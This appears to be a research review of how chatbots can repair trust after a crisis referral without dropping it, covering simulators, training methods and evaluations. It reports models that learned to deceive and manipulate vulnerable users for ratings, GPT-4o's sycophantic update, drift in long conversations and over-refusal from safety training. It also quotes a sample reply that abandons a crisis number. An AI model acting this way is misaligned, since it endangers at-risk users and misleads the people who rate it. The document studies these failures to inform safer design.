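The most detailed working example is ALLY, a simulator that Chai, Yang and colleagues describe in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*. An existing language model, GPT-6 Luna, follows written instructions to play both the counsellor and the client, and fixed rules in ordinary code track the relationship between them. The researchers didn't train any assistant on the results.

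Before a session, ALLY gives the client a fear about how other people will treat them, and three or four triggers based on it. Each trigger is something counsellors commonly do that hurts this client when done one way but not another. Marcus, for example, is 39 and likes films, but fears being asked to leave the cinema because he goes alone. He expects people to judge him for having no company. Questions about details hurt him if the counsellor keeps pressing after he hesitates, but not if the counsellor explains why details might help and lets him choose how much to say.

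The client is always in one of four hidden states. Each time the counsellor speaks, a model with access to the client's triggers judges whether the remark touched one, and the rules update the state.

| State | How the client behaves | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Works with the counsellor as usual | A slight hurt leads to a micro rupture, and a clear one to a major rupture |
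| Micro rupture | Answers less fully and less willingly | A brief check-in or a change of approach ends it; another hurt makes it major |
| Major rupture | Gives nothing useful, or agrees without meaning it | Repair begins once the counsellor openly addresses what happened, or changes approach and acknowledges the strain |
| Repairing | Explains a little at a time, and isn't ready to go back to the task | The state returns to intact once the counsellor has dealt with the cause and spent at least two turns without a new hurt |

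### How the counsellor finds out

The counsellor can't see the client's state or triggers. It relies on an "observer", the same model given different instructions, which reads the conversation and the client's intake form. Before reporting a rupture, the observer has to quote the client's words as evidence, compare them with how this client usually talks, and consider an innocent explanation. Phrases such as "I don't know" don't count as evidence by themselves. The main difference between a micro rupture and a major one is whether the client still gives the counsellor anything it can use.

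After a micro rupture, the counsellor adds a one-turn check-in. If the strain is over the task, it clears up a misunderstanding or adjusts the activity. If the strain is over the goal, it asks whether this is what the client wants to work on. If the strain is in the bond, it invites the client's reaction. It then accepts the answer and normally doesn't check in again for two turns, which limits how often it can annoy a client who was fine.

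After a major rupture, the counsellor pauses the planned work and attempts a four-step repair, adapted from the exploratory repair that therapists use. It attends to the change in the client, explores what felt difficult, admits its own part in the rupture, and agrees with the client on how to continue the task. If the client says that nothing is wrong and returns to the problem, the counsellor drops the subject.

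In Marcus's session, the counsellor asks for his exact thoughts during a moment of anxiety. He answers that nothing comes to mind and that he isn't explaining it well. The counsellor asks about feelings or body sensations instead, and he says it's probably nothing. The counsellor then notes that his answers have become shorter and asks how that part of the conversation was for him. Marcus says he felt pushed to give details after he had said it was hard to picture.

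He has now named the cause, so the counsellor skips the second step. The counsellor admits that it kept asking, and he confirms that this was the problem. When it asks what would be more comfortable, he says it could ask what he wants to talk about and be okay with him not being sure.

ALLY then revises the rest of the session. It records that the counsellor shouldn't keep pressing Marcus for exact thoughts or sensations, and it replaces a detailed account of one anxious episode with a brief sketch. It keeps the same therapy technique, which it changes only if a client refuses the activity itself. This happened seven times in 228 sessions. A developer who adapted ALLY for safety interventions would have to prevent it from replacing crisis numbers when a user refuses them.

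### What the results show

Chai and colleagues checked the observer's reports against the clients' hidden states.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Major ruptures detected within two turns | 57 of 59 (96.6%) |
| Micro ruptures detected within two turns | 95 of 117 (81.2%) |
| False alarms when there was no rupture | 29 of 5,635 (0.5%) |
| Major ruptures resolved | 55 of 57 (96.5%) |
| Sessions that completed the planned work | 223 of 228 (97.8%) |

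A counsellor who misses a micro rupture may make it worse. Laura, another simulated client, wants help with how harshly she judges herself after forgetting a film she had promised the children at her daycare. The counsellor asks which part of her job she would like to look at, and she answers, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state is now a micro rupture, but the observer reports nothing. The counsellor then asks what good planning looks like, and she says, "Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway." This is a major rupture, and it takes several more turns to repair.

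The researchers also removed parts of the system and reran 100 sessions. A language model rated the counselling from 0 to 6. The average was 4.84 for the full system, 4.66 without the revised plans, and 4.22 without repair.

Twenty licensed therapists rated 20 of the repairs on five-point scales, with five therapists rating each repair. Average scores were between moderately good and good, from 3.52 for how appropriate the repair plan was to 3.72 for how plausible the client's reaction was. In the study by Lee and colleagues, experts gave lower ratings to single-sentence repairs by current models, but the two studies used different questions and neither included a repair by a human therapist.

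### Why this is weak evidence about people

ALLY's counsellor succeeds by doing what the simulated client is told to respond to. During a major rupture, the client is told to withhold any useful answer until the counsellor openly addresses what happened. Without repair, the client may therefore stay shut down for the rest of the session, which almost guarantees a lower quality score. The fall in score from 4.84 to 4.22 shows that repair works on simulated clients designed to need it.

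The same applies to the 55 resolved ruptures. In 54 of them, someone named what had hurt the client, and the counsellor then did the opposite of what the client feared. The repair instructions lead the counsellor towards this. A real person might hear a perfect acknowledgement and still be angry, or might have wanted something else.

Strain is also easier to detect in the simulated clients than in people. Each simulated client shows it in one or two ways taken from the 3RS manual, and Chai and colleagues warn that real clients may be subtler. Morgan, the teenager who rated her therapist well and then dropped out, would be hard to reproduce in ALLY because its clients always answer and can't leave the conversation.

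None of the sessions closely resembles the invented exchange, either. A safety check rejects any client reply that contains details of self-harm or suicide before it enters the conversation. This is a sensible precaution in a general simulator, but it excludes many of the conversations an assistant would need to practise.

### Start after the intervention

ALLY could still supply practice conversations. A developer who wanted to train an assistant could take five steps:

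1. collect or simulate conversations that begin just after a safety intervention;
2. have experts write good repairs for them;
3. train the model to imitate those repairs;
4. train it further on how whole conversations turn out;
5. test it with people.

The conversations in the first step need to include, as well as angry users, users who write "ok, thanks" and mean it, users who write the same words and give up, and users whom the assistant misunderstood. Many conversations should contain no rupture, because a model that practises only on offended users may learn to apologise to everyone.

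In simulations for *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), some models specialised for counselling became argumentative when clients resisted. The researchers suggest that these models had seen too few resistant clients in training and had learned to push harder when they met resistance.

However, language models tend to play users who are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in customer service. The simulated customers were uniformly polite, gave all the necessary information at the start, and never showed real frustration. Assistants completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

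Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an assistant's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A model that learns to recognise offence from such simulations may therefore be worst at noticing when these speakers are offended.

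Training on real conversations would help, if the people in them agree to it. *PsychePass* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) built simulated clients from anonymised records of a Chinese counselling platform, with the platform's permission. For conversations about suicide, a developer should also ask the users for permission, at a time when they are not in crisis.

### What the model must be told

ALLY's observer can work from the conversation alone because everything that hurts the client happens there. A chatbot may have no record of a crisis banner or a switch between models, so if a user says "So even you won't talk to me", it might apologise for the wrong thing.

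Each training conversation therefore needs a short record of the intervention, and the finished product has to give the model the same kind of record. In the table's version of the invented exchange, the app added the crisis number.

| What the record should contain | Example | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user saw, and when | A banner with a crisis number, after the last reply | Denying that a number appeared |
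| What produced it | The app added the banner, and another model wrote the last reply | Apologising for the wrong thing |
| The reason | The user mentioned ending their life | Making up a reason |
| Whether anyone else knows | Nobody has been alerted, but a reviewer may look | Promising privacy that the user doesn't have |
| What can't change | The number stays on the screen | Offering to take it away |

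Some training conversations should leave out the record, because software sometimes fails to provide it. The model should then admit that it can't see what the app showed and ask the user about it. No published study seems to have tested whether such a record improves repair. A developer could test this easily before training anything, by adding the record to an existing model's instructions.

### Expert-written repairs

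In the second step, clinicians write what the assistant should say next, preferably for several turns, since a user may reject the first attempt at repair. They should also explain their choices. When Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge counsellors' replies to resistant clients, adding written explanations to the training data raised its score by about four points.

Existing transcripts contain few moments suitable for training. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) used 133 transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people decide to change habits such as drinking. The transcripts contained 452 usable points at which the client argued against changing. Conversations that follow a safety intervention would be rarer still, so experts would have to write most of the repairs from scratch.

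Experts will also disagree about how good a reply is. Three people with two years of counselling training rated a sample of replies in that study. Their average agreement was 0.42 on how well a reply respected the client's position, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.13 on how well a reply kept the client's goal in view, partly because one of them rated pushy replies highly. Several clinicians should therefore review each repair, and a developer should be wary of training on examples the clinicians disagree on.

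Users' views also matter in training. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) surveyed 335 people with experience of mental health problems, who ranked qualities such as empathy and respect for the patient's autonomy. Models trained on several of these qualities at once did better than models trained on one.

### Learning by imitation

Supervised training makes a model more likely to produce the example replies. It is the simplest kind of training, but models trained this way have done poorly with resistant clients.

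Chen, Shen and Tang trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, on good replies to clients who argued against change. Another model compared its replies with those of the untrained version, so a 50% win rate would mean no difference. The trained model won 52% of comparisons on respecting the client's position and only 35% on keeping the client's goal in view. Instructing the untrained model to work with the client's resistance did much better, winning 81% and 45%, though the 45% is not clearly different from 50%. The instruction described the skill that the judge was scoring, which may have helped, but the result still suggests that a developer should write good instructions first and then check whether training adds anything.

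Training a model to imitate a counsellor's reasoning can also make it perform worse. *ODRA* (2026) generated simulated therapy sessions in which the patient's resistance changed over time, along with the counsellor's step-by-step reasoning. Training on that reasoning lowered models' scores, especially with resistant patients. The researchers mainly blame their small dataset, but add that a model kept strictly to one method copes badly when a patient disrupts that method.

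Training on examples of good replies may fall short because they don't show a model which of its own habits to drop. Preference training can, but only if the worse reply in each pair is one the model would write. When Chen, Shen and Tang used bad replies written for the purpose, their model learned to tell good from bad but carried on replying as before. Its behaviour changed only when they used its own failures. Experts' time may therefore be better spent marking the assistant's real mistakes than inventing bad examples.

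Training on pairs of single replies can also teach a model unwanted behavior. Discouraging confrontation made all three models in the study less likely to stay focused on the client's goal, and only two of them became more respectful.

### Learning from whole conversations

A good repair can seem to fail at first. If the assistant asks what it was like to get the crisis number, the user may become angrier before explaining what was wrong. A training method that scores the assistant's reply only by the user's next message would discourage the question.

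*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) describes a training method that compares replies by their effects later in the conversation. At each turn, the model writes two possible replies, and a simulation continues the conversation from each. Another model rates how the simulated person feels after each later turn. If one reply leads to clearly better ratings, it becomes the preferred reply in the training data.

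Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many conversations and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. One score for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped, so *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each reply its own credit. A judge model tracks how much understanding, emotional support and encouragement to act the simulated user still needs, with a number for each. The user's distance from having these needs met is the square root of the sum of the three numbers' squares, so needs of 6, 8 and 0 give a distance of 10. A reply's immediate credit is how much it reduces this distance, and its total credit also includes later reductions.

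With invented figures, suppose the distance is 10 just after the crisis number appears.

| The assistant's reply | Distance after the user answers | Distance at the end | Immediate credit | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what it was like to get the number | 11 | 5 | −1 | +5 |
| Changes to a more cheerful subject | 7 | 8 | +3 | +2 |

Changing the subject is the better reply when judged by the user's next message, but asking the question is better when judged by the rest of the conversation. MICA credits each reply for its effect on both, and compares it with replies at the same point in other attempts at the conversation.

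The method raised Qwen3-8B's score on a test of simulated emotional support conversations from 13.3 to 41.5, while a standard method that used one score per conversation raised it to 33.7. The larger Qwen3-32B rose from 68.9 to 84.2. But the researchers adapted their training simulator from the same test, and the larger model gained less than two points on two other tests of emotional understanding.

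*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject of safety interventions. Its 2,222 simulated scenarios include 555 in which the model has made a mistake and must regain the user's trust, and 560 in which it must keep a boundary while the user pushes against it. These resemble a mistaken intervention and a justified refusal, respectively. In the boundary scenarios, the outcome is good if the user becomes less frustrated and keeps talking, even if they still dislike the refusal. The models tested generally struggled with these scenarios.

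The training uses changes in the simulated user's distress and willingness to engage after each reply, as well as the final result. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means the user ended where they started and 100 is a realistic good outcome. The average also covers comforting people and building rapport, so it doesn't show how much the model improved at repair. The final score measures only the user's state, so a developer would need to check separately that the assistant had kept the boundary.

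*PsychePass* shows that an overall score can hide declines in particular skills. Chen, Wan and colleagues simulated counselling sessions of 40 to 50 turns and had a model compare them on twelve qualities. They used the results to train another copy of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on 100 new simulated clients. The trained version won 59.5% of comparisons with the original, lost 26% and tied the rest. It improved on nine qualities, including empathy, but got worse at handling crises, making suggestions and following ethical standards.

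The researchers attribute this to the training making the model less inclined to give direct advice, which they consider acceptable in therapy. It is much less acceptable when someone may be about to harm themselves. An assistant trained this way could become more pleasant to talk to after giving a crisis number, but less likely to give one when it is needed.

One way to prevent this is to be stricter about which reply counts as better. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a health coach and a simulated client together. A reply becomes the preferred example only if it wins across several qualities, not just on a total score. If crisis handling is one of those qualities, extra warmth can't make up for handling a crisis worse.

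### Testing with people

The best evidence on whether training with simulated users helps real ones comes from writing tasks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to act like a user. The researchers had trained another on messages that real people wrote to chatbots.

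They then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained version, so people saw no difference, even though its score in conversations with that model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The assistant that had practised with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% (95% interval 54.3% to 61.8%).

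A 20-point gain in simulation produced no gain with real people, which is a reason for caution about ALLY and the other simulators that rely on role-play. Using a more powerful model to play the user didn't clearly help either. Training the simulator on real messages did help, and larger simulators trained this way produced better assistants. For repair, those messages would have to come from people who had just received a refusal or a referral.

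Conversations about blog posts are very different from conversations about suicidal thoughts, and it would be wrong to test an unproven assistant on people in crisis. Clinicians could test it first by playing users based on cases they have known, including some who stay polite and then leave. People who have recovered from a crisis could test it next. A trial with users at risk should come only after that, with their consent and trained staff watching and able to step in.

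At each stage, the fairest comparison is with the same model without this training, but with good instructions and a record of the intervention. If the trained version does no better, the training isn't worth its risks. Testers should also check crisis handling separately and, in the final trial, ask people some days later whether they reached anyone.

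## Can a model repair trust without giving up the safety intervention?

An assistant can apologise for how it gave someone a crisis number, explain why it gave the number and suggest an easier way to get help, without withdrawing the referral. Training a model to do this is difficult because users often prefer an assistant that backs down, and developers train models partly on those preferences. Some training methods hold a safety rule fixed while improving the rest of the reply, but nobody seems to have tested them on users who object to a crisis referral.

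### How the assistant intervenes, and whether it does

*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* presents ALLY, a simulator in which clients can object to how the counsellor does an activity or refuse the task itself. Objections to the counsellor's manner outnumbered refusals 75 to 17, though ALLY's rules make manner the usual cause of hurt.

A user may likewise object to how a safety intervention was made or to what it asks them to do. A user who says "So even you won't talk to me" is mostly objecting to the manner, because the assistant gave the number abruptly and seemed to offer it instead of talking. The assistant can correct both without withdrawing the number. A user who says "I'm not ringing anyone" is refusing the task. The assistant can't make them ring, but it can keep the intervention without their agreement by leaving the number in view,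 still recommending contact with a person, and asking what would make that easier.

After a refusal, an assistant can adjust its tone, the reason it gives and any alternative it offers while still withholding the dangerous content. After an escalation, there may be nothing left to undo, but the assistant can still be honest about who knows what.

The table sorts the ten repair strategies in the 3RS by how they would affect an intervention that the user needs. The 3RS lists changing the task and changing the goal as one strategy, but they have separate rows in the table because they would affect the intervention differently.

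| Repair strategy | Effect on the intervention | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the task or the reason for it | Leaves it in place | The reason has to be true |
| Invite the person to talk about their reaction | Leaves it in place | A long discussion could delay urgent help |
| Treat defensiveness as understandable | Leaves it in place | It can slide into agreeing that the number was pointless |
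| Describe the exchange from the helper's side | Leaves it in place | An assistant can't honestly claim a therapist's feelings |
| Connect the rupture to a pattern between the two | Leaves it in place | The assistant may not remember earlier conversations |
| Connect it to the person's other relationships | Leaves it in place | It comes too early straight after a crisis number |
| Clear up a misunderstanding | May alter it | It should alter it if the assistant misread the risk |
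| Admit a part in the rupture | May alter it | Apologising for the intervention itself takes it back |
| Steer the person back to the work | May alter it | "The work" could mean the request the assistant refused |
| Change the task | May alter it | Texting a crisis line can replace calling one |
| Change the goal | Cancels it | The aim is no longer to keep the person safe |

Six of the ten strategies leave the intervention unchanged. They include the two that experts would use first, exploring the person's reaction and validating it.

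### Three replies to the same complaint

The assistant could answer "So even you won't talk to me" by giving in:

"You're right, and I'm sorry. I shouldn't have sent you that. Forget the number, and let's talk about anything you like."

This may well please the user, but it tells a person with suicidal thoughts that referring them to a crisis line was a mistake, and invites them to change the subject.

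Or the assistant could repeat the script:

"I'm sorry you're feeling this way. You're not alone. Please contact the crisis line, where trained counsellors can help."

The number survives, but the user has just complained of being sent away, and this reply sends them away again.

It could also acknowledge the hurt and hold its position:

"I can see why that felt like being sent away. We can keep talking. I gave you the number because you said you keep thinking about ending your life, and someone there can help in ways I can't. Have you done anything to hurt yourself tonight, or are you about to?"

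This reply treats the reaction as understandable, corrects the impression that the conversation is over, and gives a reason in the user's own words. The question at the end matters most, because urgent help has to come before repairing trust.

The assistant can say "We can keep talking" only if that's true. If the product is about to end the chat, the assistant will break that promise within a minute. If the user objects again, the assistant can suggest a crisis text line or offer to help write to a sister. It doesn't need to repeat the crisis line number in every message while it is still on the screen.

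Nobody has compared how people at risk respond to these replies. Some users would probably be angrier after the third than after the first, at least for a while.

### When the intervention should change

An assistant should keep a safety intervention if it was warranted and withdraw it if it was mistaken, but it can't be certain which is the case. It can revise its estimate of the risk when it learns something new, though it usually learns little about the risk from a user's displeasure.

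Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant has given a crisis hotline number to 100 users, 40 of whom are at serious risk.

| What the user writes next | Users at serious risk | Users not at serious risk | Share at serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about the number | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Explains that the words were a line from a play they are writing | 1 | 12 | 8% |
| Mentions a plan | 10 | 1 | 91% |

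Half the people in each group complain, so a complaint leaves the estimate at 40%. The explanation about the play lowers the estimate because people who aren't at risk are much more likely to give it. A real complaint may change the estimate, but it can raise it. For example, the hopelessness in "even you" is a reason for more concern.

Users can also learn which explanation makes the assistant remove the helpline number. If six of the 40 people at serious risk claimed to be writing a play, they would make up a third of everyone who gave that explanation. The assistant could therefore accept the explanation and go back to discussing the play but leave the number on the screen, which would barely inconvenience a playwright.

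An assistant can correct a misreading without giving in to the user. To the man who mentioned that one drink now tired him, the assistant could have written, "I misread that. You were telling me how things have changed." Lee and colleagues gave their models a definition in which a therapist who clears up a misunderstanding generally doesn't explore what it meant. Clearing up the misunderstanding may also be enough after a mistaken intervention.

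Safety training can cause these mistakes. *RISA* (2026), which proposes a way to check a model's first reply and correct unnecessary refusals, describes earlier work in which a little safety data made models safer but too much made them refuse harmless requests. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that the problem is worse in therapy, where clients may need to stay with distressing memories and challenge their own thinking. A model trained to protect people from distress will interrupt them. The argument is persuasive for a product built for therapy, but a general assistant often can't tell whether someone describing a trauma is doing an exercise or is in trouble.

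Earlier messages can help with that. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that becomes clear only over several messages, without overreacting to ordinary conversations. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the rate of safe replies rose by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the increase could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

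The notes that carry safety information between conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could cause a mistaken intervention in the next conversation, and the user would not know what prompted it.

### Why training rewards giving in

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI started withdrawing it on 28 April.

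OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Developers train a model with several reward signals at once, and the weight on each affects how the model behaves. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and other features. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

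OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the model. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A crisis referral is a hard case for this kind of feedback. The invented user might well give a thumbs-up to "Forget the number" and a thumbs-down to the reply that keeps the referral. If enough people did the same, the developer's figures would show an improvement. OpenAI's account is an early assessment of an update that changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the ratings contributed.

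Williams and Carroll (2024) had already demonstrated the risk experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

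After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. It later reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's score for suicide-related replies then rose from 77% to 91% after a further update, and its score for handling emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%. These scores come from OpenAI's own tests and don't measure how often the model kept a crisis referral after a user objected to it.

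Dropping a safety intervention because a user complains may not preserve trust for long. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who sensed sycophancy stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. If an assistant removes a crisis number because a user objects to it, that user may later doubt the assistant's reassurance.

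### Long conversations

Repair takes time, and safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that broke its safety rules. OpenAI has since reported over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder.

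*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) found that models in simulated mental health conversations gradually took on roles they shouldn't take or made promises they couldn't keep. They crossed boundaries significantly more often in Chinese than in English, so a developer who tests only in English may underestimate the problem.

Even a small chance of yielding adds up over repeated objections. If an assistant had a 98% chance of keeping the intervention after each objection, and the chances were independent, it would keep the intervention through ten objections only 82% of the time. One good reply to "So even you won't talk to me" is therefore weak evidence that the assistant would keep the intervention if the user kept objecting.

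### Why a weighted sum isn't enough

A developer might try to balance the two aims by scoring each reply for satisfaction and safety and adding the scores. Suppose each is scored out of 10, with satisfaction counting for 60% of the total and safety for 40%.

| Reply | Safety | Satisfaction of a mildly hurt user | Total | Satisfaction of a very angry user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 9 | 6.2 |
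| Repeats the script | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Acknowledges and holds | 9 | 6 | **7.2** | 3 | 5.4 |

When the user is mildly hurt, a reply that keeps the safety intervention scores a full point higher than one that drops it, but when the user is very angry it scores lower, even though the danger is the same. A model trained on a weighted sum therefore learns to back down when someone is upset enough.

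Changing the weights only changes how upset a user must be before the reply that gives in wins. With equal weights, the reply that holds firm wins for this angry user, 6.0 to 5.5. But if an angrier user rated it 1 for satisfaction, it would score 5.0 and lose. Adding a reward for thumbs-up ratings amounts to giving satisfaction more weight, so less upset users also get the reply that gives in. When satisfaction has 75% of the weight, even the mildly hurt user gets it.

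### A limit on dropped interventions

The alternative is to take safety out of the bargain. The developer trains the model to repair as well as it can, on condition that it drops no more than a fixed share of warranted interventions:

maximise *R*, subject to *D* ≤ *c*

Here *R* is the average quality of the repair, *D* is the share of warranted interventions that the assistant drops after an objection, and *c* is the cap, perhaps 1%. Clinicians should judge *R*, because a user's satisfaction is a poor measure of repair.

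*RISA* describes Safe RLHF, an existing method with this structure. Safe RLHF collects people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, trains a separate model to score each, and then maximises helpfulness subject to a safety constraint.

Training can enforce such a cap with a penalty that adjusts itself, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, as they would with fixed weights. Each dropped intervention subtracts *λ* points from the reward. Training raises *λ* while *D* is above the cap and can lower it when *D* falls below. If the satisfaction scores in the table stood for repair, giving in to the very angry user would gain 6 points over holding, so holding would score higher once *λ* passed 6. If giving in to other users earned a bigger reward, and the model still dropped too many interventions, the penalty would keep rising.

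A cap on how often a model drops the intervention, averaged across all users, can hide failures concentrated in a small group, as the experiment by Williams and Carroll shows. If 2% of users are especially likely to reward the model for giving in, it could drop the intervention for all of them and still meet a cap of 2%. The developer therefore needs separate caps for the angriest users, for long conversations and for each language.

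A simpler safeguard for a crisis banner is to have software outside the model keep the number on the screen whatever the model writes. But the model could still tell the user to ignore the number, so the developer would need to count that as dropping the intervention too.

No cap can correct a wrong judgment about risk. If the assistant missed a hint and never intervened, it has no intervention to drop, so the record shows no violation. If it mistook a line from a play for a confession, and the developer's records label the referral as warranted, the cap trains the assistant to defend its mistake. A second cap, on mistaken interventions that the assistant keeps after a convincing explanation, would discourage stubbornness. But it depends on the same labels, so better risk assessment has to come from something other than a cap.

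### Safe partial help instead of flat refusal

OpenAI has used a related idea on a large scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to focus on whether its answer would be safe. Earlier training focused on whether the request looked malicious, and the model either complied or refused.

The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted subjects, it gives general information without the dangerous details. When even partial help would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and offers an alternative.

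Reinforcement learning then rewards each reply by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response with a severe safety violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. A refusal can still get a good reward, because helpfulness includes supporting the user's underlying wellbeing and goals as well as doing what they asked.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores is harder to exploit than adding them. If we divide the scores in the earlier table by 10 and use satisfaction as helpfulness, giving in scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while holding firm scores 0.27 even with the very angry user. But if that user's satisfaction fell to 0.1, holding firm would score 0.09, less than giving in. Multiplication sets a firm limit only if dropping a warranted referral counts as a severe violation, with a safety score of 0.

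Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and then two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Human reviewers judged the replies to 2,000 requests on subjects related to wrongdoing, without seeing OpenAI's rules or knowing which model had written each reply.

| Comparison | Safety training | Replies rated safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
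| Matched versions | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched versions | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe completion (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The matched versions are a better comparison, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. Unsafe responses from models trained on safe completions also tended to be less harmful.

Automated scoring of about 9,000 requests gave broadly similar results. The helpfulness of safe replies to malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about wrongdoing.

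These results suggest that developers can make refusals more useful without making them much less safe. They are weaker evidence about repair after a crisis referral. Yuan and colleagues list wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private information as subjects, but not suicide, and they judged individual replies without testing what happened when someone objected. OpenAI has since built on the method for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

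### Making refusals more supportive

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to change how a model refuses but not when, so that the model explains its refusal and offers something constructive.

In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 example replies for refusing requests about suicide, drugs, violence, weapons and sexual crimes. They based the replies on methods such as psychological first aid, and a psychology expert reviewed them. Each reply declines supportively, suggests a small calming or self-help step, points to outside help and ends with encouragement. The researchers matched the replies to 8,019 risky requests.

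They then tried to get Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, to respond like this in two ways, by giving it detailed instructions and by training it on the examples. Another language model judged the responses to 500 new requests. The last two rows of the table come from a separate test, which pairs safe requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that really are unsafe.

| Measure | Ordinary model | With detailed instructions | After training |
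|---|---|---|---|
| Refused risky requests | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Pointed to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the user's situation (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Refused safe requests by mistake | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Refused the similar unsafe requests | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

The instructions improved almost everything but doubled the rate of mistaken refusals. The trained model looked perfect on familiar subjects but refused only 15% of unsafe requests in the separate test. It also overused its crisis template by treating some factual or harmless questions as emergencies, and it sometimes mistook a victim or witness for someone planning violence.

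Barmina and colleagues attribute the loss of relevance to the narrow set of examples, which seems likely when 14 replies have to cover thousands of requests. The judge also scored replies higher for qualities the instructions specified, such as pointing to outside help, so some of the improvement with instructions was predictable. Every conversation had a single turn, and nobody measured whether the replies helped anyone. But the study shows why a developer who teaches a model to refuse more kindly must check that it still refuses when it should.

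### What VERA-MH measures

VERA-MH, an open evaluation from the mental health company Spring Health, partly addresses this question. As *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes, one language model simulates users who may be suicidal, another judges how the chatbot responds, and the software combines the results into a rating.

The judge considers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of AI. It can rate each as best practice, as less than ideal but unlikely to do harm, or as potentially very harmful.

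In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an earlier version against clinicians' judgments. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and three clinicians rated each one. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between the automated judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81.

The chatbots were much better at sounding kind than at finding out whether the user was safe. Their most common serious failure was not asking whether the user was suicidal or in danger, which clinicians found in 53% of their ratings on that point. In 15% of ratings on human care, the chatbot hadn't given a specific crisis service open around the clock. Clinicians found serious harm in fewer than 1% of their ratings on supportive conversation.

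VERA-MH would probably penalize both of the poor replies to the invented user, because it marks chatbots down for discouraging human support, as "Forget the number" does, and for robotic or repetitive answers. Its simulated users vary in how much danger they are in and how openly they talk about it, but the study doesn't describe making them object to a referral. A chatbot could therefore score well without being tested on whether it withdraws a referral when a user objects. DistressBench also scores compassion and referral separately.

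### Scoring repair and safety together

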